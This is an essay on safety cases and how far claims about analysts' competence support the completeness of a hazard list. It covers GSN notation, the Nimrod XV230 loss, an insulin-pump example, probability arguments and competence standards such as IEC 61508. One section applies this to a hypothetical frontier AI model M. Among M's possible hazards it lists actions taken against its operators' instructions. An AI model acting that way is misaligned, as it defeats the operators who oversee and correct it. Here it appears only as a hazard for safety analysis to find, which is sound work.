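# Claims of personnel competence as evidence in safety cases

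## Safety cases, hazard lists and the place of claims about people

A safety case is an organised set of reasons and evidence for believing that people can use a system safely enough for a particular purpose and in a particular setting. Safety cases are established practice in nuclear power, rail signalling, offshore oil and gas, and defence, where the developer or operator usually has to satisfy a regulator or a customer before the system goes into service. The author splits the main claim, that the system is safe, into smaller claims until a test report, a calculation or an inspection record can support each one.

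Safety cases usually split the claim by hazard, which is a condition or event that could lead to harm. This requires hazard identification first, which means examining a system's design, use and surroundings for what could go wrong. The results are recorded in a hazard list, which standards also call a hazard log. The rest of the case is structured around that list, and a common reason for trusting the list is that competent, independent people drew it up. That reason is a personnel claim, which is a claim in a safety case about the people who did a piece of work.

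### An argument over all hazards

Many authors draw their safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The definitions below follow the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) by the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network.

| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example |
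|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | System is acceptably safe to operate |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that links a goal to its sub-goals | Argument over all hazards |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Evidence about hazard 1 |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that fixes the scope of a claim or strategy | Hazard list |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement deliberately left without support | All hazards are completely and correctly identified |
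| Justification | Oval marked J | A rationale for a goal or strategy | A domain standard permits this approach |

Lines with solid arrowheads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads run to context, assumptions and justifications.

All the examples except the last come from one small diagram in Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011). The top goal is "System is acceptably safe to operate". The strategy below it, "Argument over all hazards", leads down to two goals, "Hazard 1 mitigated" and "Hazard 2 mitigated", each with its own evidence further down. The hazard list and the assumption that it is complete and correct are attached to the side of the strategy.

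The whole argument depends on those two side elements. Write L for the set of hazards on the list and H for the set of hazards the system really has. The lower goals establish, at best, that every hazard in L is under control. The top goal needs the same for H. The step from one to the other is safe only if L leaves out nothing in H that matters, and this is the completeness claim: that the list omits nothing important enough to change the safety decision. In terms of risk,

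total risk = risk from hazards in L + risk from hazards in H but not in L,

and the evidence in the diagram bears on the first term alone. More testing against the listed hazards can shrink the first term as far as anyone likes without touching the second. (The sum is itself a simplification, since hazards can combine.)

In the diagram, the completeness claim sits in an oval, which in GSN marks a statement that the author has chosen not to support. GSN permits this, and the standard states explicitly that the notation documents an asserted argument and does not establish its truth. But it is odd to leave the claim unsupported when every branch depends on it, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove it outright. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes the difficulty as one of search, since analysts have finite resources to examine a potentially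 infinite range of circumstances a system may meet and ways it may fail.

The search for hazards went badly in the case of the Royal Air Force aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, as Haddon-Cave (2017) recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had already drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, found that this safety case "missed the key dangers". It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, and a widespread belief that the aircraft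 was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years had undermined the work. Haddon-Cave's summary, which Parallel Project Training reprints in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that proper skill, care and attention would have revealed the fire risks and prevented the accident.

One disaster shows that hazard work can be poor even with an experienced manufacturer and a named independent adviser in place, though not how often such teams fail. It also suggests that competence matters, because Haddon-Cave attributed the failure to people and thought that more careful analysts would have found the dangers.

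### Separating safety from confidence in safety

Hawkins and colleagues cite the Nimrod Review for many of the faults they want to correct. They complain that safety cases include any material with a "possible bearing on the safety of the system", which mixes claims about the machine and the paperwork in one rambling argument where readers can no longer see the gaps. They propose an assured safety argument with two linked parts. The safety argument records how the system's design and operation control each hazard, and the confidence argument gives reasons to believe the safety argument.

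Every goal in the safety argument must be a claim about the system, its parts or their properties, and documents such as test reports may appear there only as evidence or context. A personnel claim such as "the analysts were competent" cannot be a goal, because it describes no property of the system and controls no hazard. If it belongs anywhere in the case, it belongs in the confidence argument.

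The confidence argument has to defend the assertions that an author makes implicitly by linking elements of the safety argument. An author who draws a strategy under a goal asserts an inference, namely that controlling each hazard is enough to make the system acceptably safe. An author who links a hazard list to the strategy makes an assertion about context, that this is the right list for this system in this use. An author who places a test report under "Hazard 1 mitigated" asserts a solution, that the evidence is good enough for the claim above it. Hawkins and colleagues mark each link with a small black square, called an assurance claim point, and attach a piece of confidence argument to it.

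The inference and the context need separate defences because they can fail separately. Rushby points out that a similar argument over hazards treats the hazards as independent and ignores their combinations, which would be a fault even if the list of hazards were perfect. If the list omits a hazard, the argument is also flawed, even if the inference is sound.

Hawkins and colleagues ask for two kinds of confidence in a hazard list. It must be appropriate to the system, application and setting, and it must be trustworthy, meaning free from flaw. Reviewers commonly judge trustworthiness by looking at the process that produced the list. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), which develops the 2011 proposal, replaces the bare assumption about completeness with a confidence argument. It mentions the competence of the people who ran the tests when discussing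 the trustworthiness of stress-test results. For a hazard list, it mentions the sufficiency of the identification process and leaves the people implicit, although it advises in general that competent, authorised individuals or organisations should compile or approve evidence.

At each claim point, the confidence argument has to persuade a sceptical reader of three things:

1. There are grounds for thinking the assertion probably true.
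2. The author has identified the remaining uncertainties.
3. Those uncertainties are too small to cause concern.

Such an uncertainty is called an assurance deficit, which is a gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence in some part of the argument. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of source code that nobody has checked for infinite loops. The missing check is not evidence that a loop exists, but it helps the author identify where there could be a problem.

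An author can respond to a deficit by changing the design, restricting how people use the system, adding an independent line of evidence to the safety argument, or gathering more evidence for the confidence argument. Some deficits will remain. For each of these, the author has to show that contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, that the rest of the safety case would hold up reasonably well if the assertion were false, or both. Hawkins and colleagues keep this reasoning qualitative and leave numerical scoring to others. They also rely on expert judgement to decide how much risk a deficit carries, so the argument depends on people to assess its gaps as well.

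### The branch that the insulin pump leaves open

The worked example is a safety case for a hypothetical insulin pump. The top goal is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the strategy is to address five credible hazards: hypoglycaemia (too little sugar in the blood), hyperglycaemia (too much), electric shock, infection, and allergic reaction to the pump's materials. The argument's context consists of the design documents, the list of credible hazards, the details of patients and settings, and the definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use". Each of these four items has a claim point. The one on the hazard list, ACP.A2, requires sufficient confidence that the list is complete and correct, since an omitted or badly defined hazard might invalidate the safety claim.

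Hawkins and colleagues then develop a different branch, on the design documents. They consider whether a word processor might have corrupted the file, whether someone referenced the wrong version, and whether a patient might have altered the pump. They conclude that the case is not very sensitive to a corrupted file, because testing and analysis of the pump as built would expose a mistake in its documentation.

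The hazard list has no such backup. The listed hazards determine the goals, and the goals determine what evidence the developer collects, so an unlisted hazard leads to neither. Testing may reveal it by chance, but the argument doesn't require anyone to look for it. An author who wants to accept a remaining deficit in the list will therefore find it hard to argue that the rest of the case would survive an omission, and has to argue, mostly from how the list was produced, that a serious omission is unlikely.

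The later SCSC documents divide ACP.A2 in two, one claim point for citing the correct and current list and another for the list being complete and correct. Neither document fills them in. A plausible version would run as follows:

- The list is appropriate. It covers this version of the pump, and the patients and settings that the safety case covers.
- The list is trustworthy.
  - Grounds: the team followed a recognised method of hazard identification; they had the current design and good information about use; they were competent for the task and independent; records of past failures contain no relevant kind of hazard that the list lacks.
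  - Deficits: for example, nobody on the team had treated diabetic patients, or the records cover only older pumps.
  - Acceptability: for each deficit that remains, a reason to think that it hides no serious hazard.

The personnel claim is one ground among several, and the others can partly check it. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps*, built a hazard classification and applied it to adverse-event data on infusion pumps. A reviewer could compare a pump's hazard list with such a record, and any relevant category missing from the list would count against its completeness, however qualified the analysts were. Like any retrospective method, this check catches only what has gone wrong before, so it can miss new hazards in a new design.

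Knowledge of the people matters more for hazards of that second sort. *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems* describes how confusing U200 insulin with the standard U100, which is half as concentrated, could produce a two-fold difference in dose. The pump example lists hypoglycaemia and divides it by delivery mode and then, for mealtime and correction doses, by whether the patient commanded the infusion. A pump loaded with U200 by mistake could deliver exactly the volume set and still give twice the intended dose. An engineer reviewing the pump's own malfunctions might well miss this, while someone who knows how patients obtain and load insulin seems more likely to raise it. The team's make-up is therefore relevant evidence, though how much it adds depends on several steps between having the right people and having the right hazard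 list.

A claim about personnel can also be used to address a deficit in a safety case. In the *Assurance Case Guidance* version of the insulin pump example, a relatively inexperienced engineer wrote the design document. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group treats this as a deficit in the document's trustworthiness and addresses it with an additional independent review. Similarly, if a hazard analyst is new to insulin pumps, a second, independent analyst could review the hazard list. This is sensible, but it replaces one claim about personnel with another, because the reviewer's competence also needs support.

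Hawkins and colleagues tell safety-case writers to keep breaking down the positive grounds until no reasonable observer would deny that the cited item is evidence in favour. A training certificate easily passes that test, though it may be only weak evidence that its holder can analyse hazards. Whether the evidence is sufficient has to be judged by its deficits. A confidence argument that cites qualifications but lists no doubts about them therefore doesn't show that they are sufficient.

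Rushby rejects part of this apparatus. He reads a GSN context as only a definition of terms, which cannot be right or wrong, so he sees no purpose in attaching a claim point to one. He also thinks that nobody has a good way to measure what a confidence claim adds to a step of reasoning, and would allow such claims only where evidence directly supports a claim. In his own version of an argument over hazards, "The only system hazards are H1, H2, and H3" is an explicit assumption, supported by a description of the hazard analysis and a discussion of why the method should find all the hazards. This is arguably cleaner, since it makes completeness an ordinary claim that needs evidence. But it does not remove the need for a personnel claim, because a description of an analysis is only as credible as the work it describes. A reviewer who asks who did that work is asking about the evidence, which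 is where Rushby does permit confidence claims.

### The claim for model M

The same structure carries over to artificial intelligence. Let M be a hypothetical frontier AI model, that is, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, and suppose that its developer writes a safety case that argues over a list of hazards. The list might include help with building weapons, intrusion into computer networks, and actions that M takes against its operators' instructions. A reviewer asks why anyone should believe that the list is complete, and the developer replies:

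"The hazard analysis of model M was carried out by competent, independent people."

The sentence is about the analysts, so under the sorting rule of Hawkins and colleagues it is kept separate from the claims about M itself. It belongs at the claim point on M's hazard list, as one reason to trust the list, and it needs its own evidence and list of deficits. As worded, it leaves out which task the analysts were competent at and whom they were independent of.

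## The argument from competent people to a complete hazard list

A reviewer may accept that competent, independent people analysed model M and conclude from this that M's hazard list is complete. That conclusion depends on several unstated beliefs connecting the claim about the analysts to the claim about the list.

McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, describe a way to find such beliefs. They argue that evidence is always evidence of some conclusion, and that calling something evidence compresses an argument, often leaving out premises. Their example is a rock on the floor beyond a broken window. To find what is missing from "there is a rock here, so a rock broke the window", they imagine a smart, well-informed opponent who agrees about the rock but denies the conclusion. That opponent might believe that the rock was already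 there before the window broke. Anyone who thinks it was not should add that as a premise, then look for another way the opponent could deny the conclusion.

The same exercise works on the personnel claim. An opponent could accept everything on the analysts' CVs and still doubt the list, because the team had three days and an outdated design, or because good analysts miss serious hazards more often than people suppose, or because this system can fail in ways that nobody has seen before. Ruling these out gives an argument with four premises:

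1. The analysts had the stated abilities and independence.
2. They used them on this analysis, with enough time, information and authority.
3. People so equipped usually find the hazards that matter.
4. The hazards of this system lie within what such people can know.

Therefore the list is complete enough.

This "therefore" is weaker than the one in a mathematical proof. McCardel and colleagues advise against strengthening it with a fifth premise such as "if all of this holds, the list is complete", because a premise like that nearly always claims too much. Competent people with good information can still overlook something in an ordinary system. The four premises also depend on each other, so a reviewer can't be more confident that all four hold than that the least certain one does. The developer's sentence about M addresses only the first premise.

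### Having the abilities and using them

Qualifications are weaker evidence of ability than they look. Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with control and protection systems that have to work correctly. In *Competency Based Assessment in Functional Safety*, Generowicz (2013), who holds one of the field's best-known certificates, regards them as essentially an indication of training and knowledge, not of competence.

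The objection is a good one against certificates, but a developer can support the premise with better evidence, such as the analysts' past work on similar systems and a description of the team as a whole. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning, say that hazard analysis typically needs people with a broad range of expertise. For these systems, that includes end users, safety experts, and specialists in autonomous systems and in the particular type of machine learning. Checking whether a team lacks a kind of expertise is much easier than judging how talented its members are.

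Able people can also do poor work. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, identifies three weaknesses in current practice: confirmation bias, assurance done after the fact, and safety cases as a paperwork exercise. Any of these could spoil a strong team's analysis. Analysts who already believe the system is safe will tend to notice what supports that belief, as seems to have happened with the Nimrod. If they start work after the design is final, a newly found hazard is expensive to fix and unwelcome. And if they expect nobody to act on their report, they have little reason to spend another week investigating a doubtful hazard.

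The best reply is that serious work leaves evidence. A developer can produce the minutes of the hazard meetings, the version of the design that the team worked from, the proposed hazards that the team rejected and why, and any design changes that followed. A team that didn't take the analysis seriously would find these hard to produce. This makes the second premise fairly easy to support, but the support comes from records of the analysis, and the analysts' CVs add almost nothing to it.

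### Whether such people find the hazards that matter

The third premise is a generalisation about success rates, and a complete list requires a very high success rate for each hazard. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has 20 serious hazards and that a good team has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently. The chance that the team finds all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the chance per hazard is 99%, it is about 82%. A team with a 95% success rate could therefore deserve an excellent reputation and still produce an incomplete list more often than not. Its reputation may also overstate its ability, because nobody sees the hazards it missed until something goes wrong.

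A defender can answer that the calculation is too pessimistic. Analysts who find one route to an insulin overdose will probably look for others, so finding one makes finding the rest more likely, and the chance of finding them all is higher than the multiplication implies. Controls also overlap, so an alarm for low blood sugar could protect a patient from an overdose whose cause nobody listed. And the list can count as complete even if it omits hazards that would not change the decision.

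These points are fair and together might raise the 36% considerably. But the overlap between controls is a property of the pump, so a developer would have to show it separately. The defender could also make the weaker claim that competent people find more hazards than other people do. This is easier to believe, but it only supports the conclusion that the list is better than it might have been.

### Hazards beyond the analysts' knowledge

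The fourth premise faces the objection from novelty. Analysts learn about hazards largely from existing systems, and a new system may fail in an unprecedented way. Some failures are also emergent, meaning they arise from the interaction of parts, users and surroundings even though each part works as designed.

*Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) repeats an observation by the reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini that engineers usually use software to build relatively new systems, so past experience is hard to use. Bloomfield and colleagues extend this concern to machine learning. Checklists and experience from earlier systems may need adapting because autonomous systems interact with their environment, can change it, and may not behave deterministically.

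A team can miss hazards because a system is new, even if it rarely overlooks them in familiar systems. If a team had found 95% of the hazards in thirty insulin pumps, that record would be evidence of how well it analyzes insulin pumps. A reviewer of model M has to decide which past systems M resembles, and the team's record on earlier models may mean little if M can do things those models could not. Adding more analysts won't help much if they all learned from the same earlier systems.

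Bloomfield and colleagues give a table of defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, with possible responses. When completeness is difficult to justify, they suggest a broad range of SQEP (suitably qualified and experienced personnel, a British term) at every stage, along with simulation. When causes are difficult to identify, they suggest simulation and SQEP in machine learning. When SQEP are hard to find, they suggest training staff and expanding the team. These responses are sensible if somebody has the missing knowledge. If nobody has it yet, only simulation has much chance of helping, because a simulated run can produce a situation that no analyst imagined. However, the simulator may not represent the real world accurately, which is another defeater in the same table.

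Perhaps the best reply to the novelty objection is to list harms and leave the mechanisms open. Bloomfield and colleagues think a complete set of accident categories may be relatively straightforward to justify, because analysts can describe accidents generically, by severity and the number of people affected. Someone who can't foresee how model M might get into a utility's computers can still list a regional power cut. But completeness is harder to justify for hazards that come from a system's functions, such as misclassifying a waypoint, because they are specific to the system and sometimes to the mission. Engineers mostly control causes, so a list that contains "power cut" and none of the ways M could cause one gives M's designers little to work with, even if it covers every category of accident.

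Competent analysts may also know where their knowledge runs out and can say so, which lets the developer restrict how people use the system. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a limited first deployment when the likelihood of machine-learning failures is hard to quantify. Knowing these limits may be the most useful thing competence adds to the analysis of a novel system. However, it is evidence that the analysts know roughly where the hazard list is likely to be incomplete, rather than evidence that the list is complete.

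### Evidence about the work and evidence about the system

Claims about analysts are process evidence, which concerns how people produced something, rather than product evidence, which concerns the thing itself. Habli and colleagues examine the use of process evidence in place of product evidence. In civil aviation, software whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet a target of about one failure in a billion flying hours. Statistical testing before service can generally demonstrate rates no lower than one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 hours, and by one estimate that Habli and colleagues cite, testing to the aviation target would take 114,155 years. Two major standards, IEC 61508 for functional safety in general and DO-178B for airborne software, therefore require developers to follow a prescribed process, which is more rigorous for more critical software.

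Habli and colleagues see a "large inductive gap" between a good process and a safe product. They cite the safety engineer Redmill, who held that the prescribed processes rest on value judgements, and McDermid, who thought the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes produce software with lower failure rates. McDermid did not consider his assessment conclusive.

Reviewers make the same substitution with hazard lists, for much the same reason. No test can show directly that nothing is missing from a list, so they look at the method and the people instead. The inference is longer here, since a reviewer has to reason from the people to the quality of their analysis, from the analysis to the list, and from the list to the system.

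Habli and colleagues keep process evidence but narrow its role. In their example, software in an air-to-air missile must not contribute to a premature launch. The main argument rests on the results of black-box tests, which check the software's behaviour without examining its code. A separate process argument justifies trust in those results. One of its goals is to show that the testing team is competent, based on claims about the team's qualifications and its independence from the designers. A process can fail because of incompetent personnel, but also because of ambiguous notations, unreliable tools or flawed methods.

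Claims about competence are harder to use in this supporting role for a hazard list. A test result is already evidence about the missile, and the testers' competence makes it more believable. A hazard list is evidence about the hazards on it, but hardly any evidence that there are no others. Evidence of completeness has to come from elsewhere, such as incident records or a second analysis that finds no new hazards. Claims about people can support such evidence, as Habli and colleagues intend, but without it the argument for completeness depends entirely on those claims. The missile argument assumes that the analysts correctly identified all hazardous failures, though Habli and colleagues note that a full version would argue for this.

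The hazard-analysis template by Bloomfield and colleagues separates claims about personnel from claims about the results of the analysis. The use of SQEP is one of the inputs, along with suitable risk criteria and a suitable process, and the template introduces it in a single sentence, "for completeness". The claim that the analysis identifies all relevant scenarios is one of the outputs, and its evidence includes minutes of review meetings, simulation results, and incident reports from operation. A developer who followed the template could not offer the claim about SQEP in place of the claim about scenarios.

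Hawkins and colleagues ask both whether a hazard list is trustworthy and whether it is appropriate. Competence is a better reason to think the list trustworthy than to think it appropriate, because careful, able analysts make fewer mistakes, but whether the list is appropriate depends on how well it matches the safety claim. Suppose that a team analyses M as a chatbot that can only return text, and that the developer later allows M to run programs and send email. The list is no longer appropriate, even though the team is just as competent and its original analysis was sound. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, argue that the only way to determine whether evidence is sufficient is to consider how well it can address a specific, explicit claim. A general statement that the analysts were competent does not show how well their list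 addresses the safety claim.

Competent analysts would probably state the scope of their work and warn against using the list outside it, and that warning would be valuable. But the person who cites the list in the safety case may be someone else, working months later, and the analysts' skill doesn't guarantee that this person will heed the warning. Hawkins and colleagues say it is generally easier to argue for the integrity of evidence than for its appropriateness, and they give each its own sub-argument so that authors attend to both. A safety case that supports its hazard list with the analysts' credentials mostly addresses the list's integrity.

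### Where the claim belongs in the diagram

An author drawing the argument in GSN might write "Hazard list, prepared by competent, independent analysts" in the context box beside the strategy. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (Graydon, 2014) shows what can go wrong. Graydon had co-written the 2011 proposal for separate confidence arguments, and he found that its use of context conflicted with the official definition.

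Readers can take a context box that cites a hazard list as only defining a term, as Rushby does, or as a claim that the document is the right list and is complete enough for the argument. That claim could easily be false. Under version 1 of the GSN standard, authors were not supposed to use context for information meant to support a claim. The 2011 proposal nevertheless relied on context this way, since nothing else in its top-level insulin pump argument established that the list was complete.

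Graydon imagines two people reviewing different parts of a large safety case. Reviewer A examines the part that cites the hazard list, takes the citation as a definition, and sees no need to check the list. Reviewer B examines a branch further down, takes the same citation as a claim that the list is fit for its role, and assumes somebody has already checked it. Because neither checks the list, the system might go into service with a significant hazard unaddressed.

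The scenario is hypothetical, and Graydon does not estimate how often it happens. His example concerns the list, not the people who made it, but reviewers could misunderstand a phrase about competent analysts in that box in the same way. Reviewer A would pass over it as background, while reviewer B would count it as a reason to trust the list.

Graydon would restrict context to definitions, written in the form "term: meaning", and put anything that could be false into an element that requires support. His revised insulin pump argument adds a goal, G8, "Hazard log contains all credible hazards", alongside the five goals about individual hazards. If there is no evidence under G8, the gap is obvious. He would also attach a confidence argument to a piece of evidence to explain where that evidence came from.

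Together, these recommendations put the hazard analysis report under G8 as evidence and the personnel claim in a confidence argument attached to the report. That argument contains the goal "The analysts were competent for this task and independent of the developer", supported by its own evidence. Hawkins and colleagues allow only claims about the system as goals in the safety argument, but G8 is a claim about a document. Rewording G8 as "The pump has no credible hazards other than those in the log" would satisfy both sets of recommendations.

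Graydon was criticising the 2011 edition, and SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) is the third version, so his complaints about wording may not all apply to it. The practical advice to make the personnel claim a goal doesn't depend on the edition. Doing so obliges the author to support the claim, but the author could still offer only a certificate as support.

### How far the claim should move a reviewer

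When people treat something as evidence for a conclusion, McCardel and colleagues explain, they take it to make the conclusion more likely than it would otherwise be. One common measure of how much more likely is the likelihood ratio. For credentials and completeness it is

likelihood ratio = P(good credentials, given a complete list) / P(good credentials, given an incomplete list),

and a reviewer updates by multiplying the prior odds of completeness by this ratio.

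Suppose that 95% of complete analyses and 90% of incomplete ones come with good credentials. These percentages, like all those in the table below, are invented. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A reviewer who began with a 50% belief that the list was complete (odds of 1 to 1) should, after seeing good credentials, have odds of about 1.06 to 1, or a belief of about 51%.

| What the reviewer learns | Share of complete analyses | Share of incomplete analyses | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
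|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analysts have good credentials | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| The analysts lack good credentials | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |
| The analysts did well in a demanding trial on a similar system | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |

The high figure for incomplete analyses matters most, and there is some reason to expect it in regulated industries. Generowicz notes that IEC 61508 and its process-industry counterpart, IEC 61511, require everyone who works on functional safety to be competent for their activities. Projects that follow these rules will have evidence of competence on file even if their hazard lists are poor. In a field where credentials are rarer, they could be a better guide to the quality of the work. If only 60% of incomplete analyses came with credentials, the ratio would be about 1.6 and the belief would rise to 61%.

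In this illustration, the absence of credentials is more informative than their presence. A reviewer who finds none should lower their confidence from 50% to 33%, while one who finds them should raise it by only one percentage point. This suggests using credentials as a screen, where a reviewer stops if they are missing and otherwise goes on to examine the analysis.

The doubt that remains can matter more than everything else in the safety case. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider the chance of an accident on the next demand, meaning the next occasion when the system has to work, such as a flight. They put an upper bound on it:

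p_L × q_L + (1 − p_L) × q_H.

A safety claim is true with probability p_L. The accident probability is at most q_L if the claim is true and at most q_H if it is false. An omission in the hazard analysis is one way the claim can be false. With q_L at one in a billion, p_L at 99% and q_H at one in a thousand, the upper bound on the accident probability is about one in 100,000. That is about 10,000 times worse than the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is false. Lowering q_L further makes practically no difference.

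If the only doubt is whether the hazard list is complete, and q_L and q_H keep the same values, a 50% belief that it is complete gives a bound of about 5.0 in 10,000. After the reviewer learns that the analysts have good credentials, the bound is about 4.9 in 10,000. Lowering it to one in 100,000 would take a belief of 99%, which requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 99.

Some of that evidence could come from operation, because accidents and near misses can expose hazards that nobody listed. But it accumulates slowly. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is 80% confident that the accident probability is at most one in 100,000 would need to see 1,000 accident-free demands before accepting even a bound of one in 10,000 on expected risk. During those demands, the people using the system are exposed to any hazards missing from the list.

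## What competence means and how it is evidenced

In the invented figures above, good credentials raised a reviewer's belief in a hazard list by one percentage point, while success in a demanding trial on a similar system raised it by thirty. The trial had more effect because it resembles the job. To judge how closely other evidence resembles the job, a reviewer has to know what "competent" means.

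Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines competence in *Why is competence important?* as being able to carry out one's duties and tasks "to a recognised standard on a regular basis". For a safety case it helps to be more specific: competence is the ability to do a specified task to a specified standard in a specified setting. The developer's sentence about model M specifies none of these. A version that did might run:

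"These five people can find the ways M could help an outsider break into a company's network when M has a web browser and can run its own code. They can do this well enough that a second specialist team would find nothing serious to add."

Somebody could show that this sentence is false, which is already an improvement.

Qualifications, experience and reputation are used as evidence of competence and are easily confused with it. A qualification shows that someone satisfied an examiner in the past. Experience is the work someone has done, which doesn't always make them better at it. In *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007), guidance issued with two professional bodies, HSE warns that practised staff can slip into bad habits or fall behind new technology without realising it. Reputation is other people's opinion of someone's ability, which may be wrong.

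A person's performance on one occasion can also differ from their competence. HSE lists reasons why staff may fail to perform competently, including commercial pressure to cut corners, poor leadership, illness and fatigue. This is why "on a regular basis" belongs in the definition. A single analysis doesn't show whether an analyst is competent, because a bad one may have one of these causes and a good one may owe something to luck or to an easy system.

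HSE also expects competent people to appreciate their own limitations and to be willing to point them out. Including willingness in the definition seems right for hazard analysis, even though it is a matter of character rather than ability. An analyst who knows they don't understand a subsystem but keeps quiet leaves the same gap in the hazard list as one who never noticed the problem.

### Why the criteria differ from system to system

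Sandom (2015) complains in *Competence Considerations for Systems Safety* that people often use the word "competence" without understanding it, even when competence is vital for safety. ABB, which supplies industrial control systems, likewise reports in its *Functional safety handbook* that clients write requirements such as "must have competent people" and in many cases cannot explain exactly what they mean.

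Sandom's approach is to identify the components of competence, specify criteria, and assess people against them. Lists of components differ little. HSE names skills, experience and knowledge. The UK Ministry of Defence adds behaviours in *JSP 815 Volume 2 Element 6 Personnel Competence Resource and Training* (2023), and tells defence organisations to identify what their safety roles need under all four headings. Sandom argues that the criteria are unique to each system.

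This is because an employer following HSE's model works out the criteria before assessing anyone. It identifies the activities that affect safety, groups them into roles, and determines what each role demands. An insulin pump company and the developer of M might both employ a "hazard and risk analyst", but one analyst has to know how patients load insulin and the other how people get language models to ignore their instructions. Apart from the skill of running a hazard meeting, the two sets of criteria would have little in common.

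Sandom also claims that safety assurance ultimately rests on people's competence and that evidence of competence is therefore essential to the validity of any safety claim. This seems too strong for some kinds of evidence, such as a calculation, which a reviewer can repeat without knowing who first did it. It is much closer to the truth for a hazard list, because only other competent people can repeat a search for hazards. Even then, it does not follow that evidence of competence is sufficient.

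### The framework for independent safety assessors

The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) provides a detailed public set of criteria. It is available from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body. An independent safety assessor judges, separately from the designers, whether a system's safety requirements are adequate and whether the system meets them. The framework sorts what an assessor needs into three categories.

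| Category | Examples in the framework | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skills | Hazard and risk analysis, criteria for acceptable risk, auditing, writing up findings | Projects described in a CV, an examined audit course |
| Behaviour | Forming a judgement, resisting improper influence, interviewing, integrity | An interview, or the account of someone who has worked with the person |
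| Knowledge | The technology and its field, law and standards, related disciplines such as human factors | A degree module, peer-reviewed papers, work on a standards committee |

The ISA Working Group gives one general list of evidence and doesn't assign items to each category. The list includes projects in CVs, training records, qualifications, peer-reviewed papers or reports, and contributions to standards and committees. Nearly everything on it relates to technical skill or knowledge, and very little would show whether someone resists pressure from a project manager.

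Buyers of assessment services are unlikely to make up for this. Under ISA Working Group guidance, the buyer describes the system, including its novelty and complexity, chooses criteria to match, and checks the assessor's claims against CVs and training records, sometimes with an interview. But buyers do not usually specify behavioural criteria, which the assessor's employer is supposed to add. So the outside buyer, who has the least chance to watch the assessor at work, also gets the least evidence about the assessor's conduct.

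The buyer must also be competent to judge the answers, or must hire a safety adviser who is. The adviser's competence then needs supporting evidence too.

The framework borrows three levels of competence from an older IET scheme. A supervised practitioner can work under direction, and a practitioner can work alone. An expert understands why people do things the way they do, knows how systems have failed, and can work in novel situations. A developer who says that M's analysts were "competent" could mean any of the three, but only the expert level seems adequate for a system as new as M.

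The ISA Working Group accepts that an assessor may not need to be able to perform a HAZOP (a hazard and operability study, in which a team systematically looks for deviations from the intended design), as long as they understand it. A developer who applies the framework to hazard analysts should require them to be able to perform one, because that is their job.

### What IEC 61508 requires

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has become stricter about competence over time. In a December 1997 draft, IEC (1997), the International Electrotechnical Commission, put the subject in an informative annex, which gives advice and imposes no duties. The annex has nine factors to consider when assessing someone:

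- engineering knowledge of the application area
- engineering knowledge of the technology
- safety engineering knowledge of the technology
- knowledge of the law and safety regulation
- how serious the consequences of failure would be
- the safety integrity level, which expresses how dependable a safety function has to be
- how novel the design, the design procedures or the application are
- how closely past experience fits the specific duties
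- how relevant the person's qualifications are to those duties

Competence should be assessed more rigorously when the consequences are worse, the integrity level is higher or the design is newer, three factors that describe the system rather than the person.

Curtis (2011), in *A fresh approach to functional safety*, an article for process engineers, explains that the first edition of IEC 61508 required competence only of people who carried out functional safety assessments, while the second edition, published in 2010, required it for all defined activities. Hazard and risk analysis is one of these activities, so the requirement now applied to hazard analysts. According to the 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines*, procedures for managing competence must also cover refreshing, updating and continued assessment. Generowicz adds that an employer has to consider a person's responsibilities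 and how much supervision they need.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) states that, to conform, an organisation must demonstrate that it has met all the relevant requirements. The organisation must therefore both have competent staff and be able to show that they are competent. But Generowicz notes that neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 61511 specifies how to define or assess competence. Two companies could both conform while requiring very different levels of competence, and a reviewer cannot tell from a safety case's claim of conformity which level the company required.

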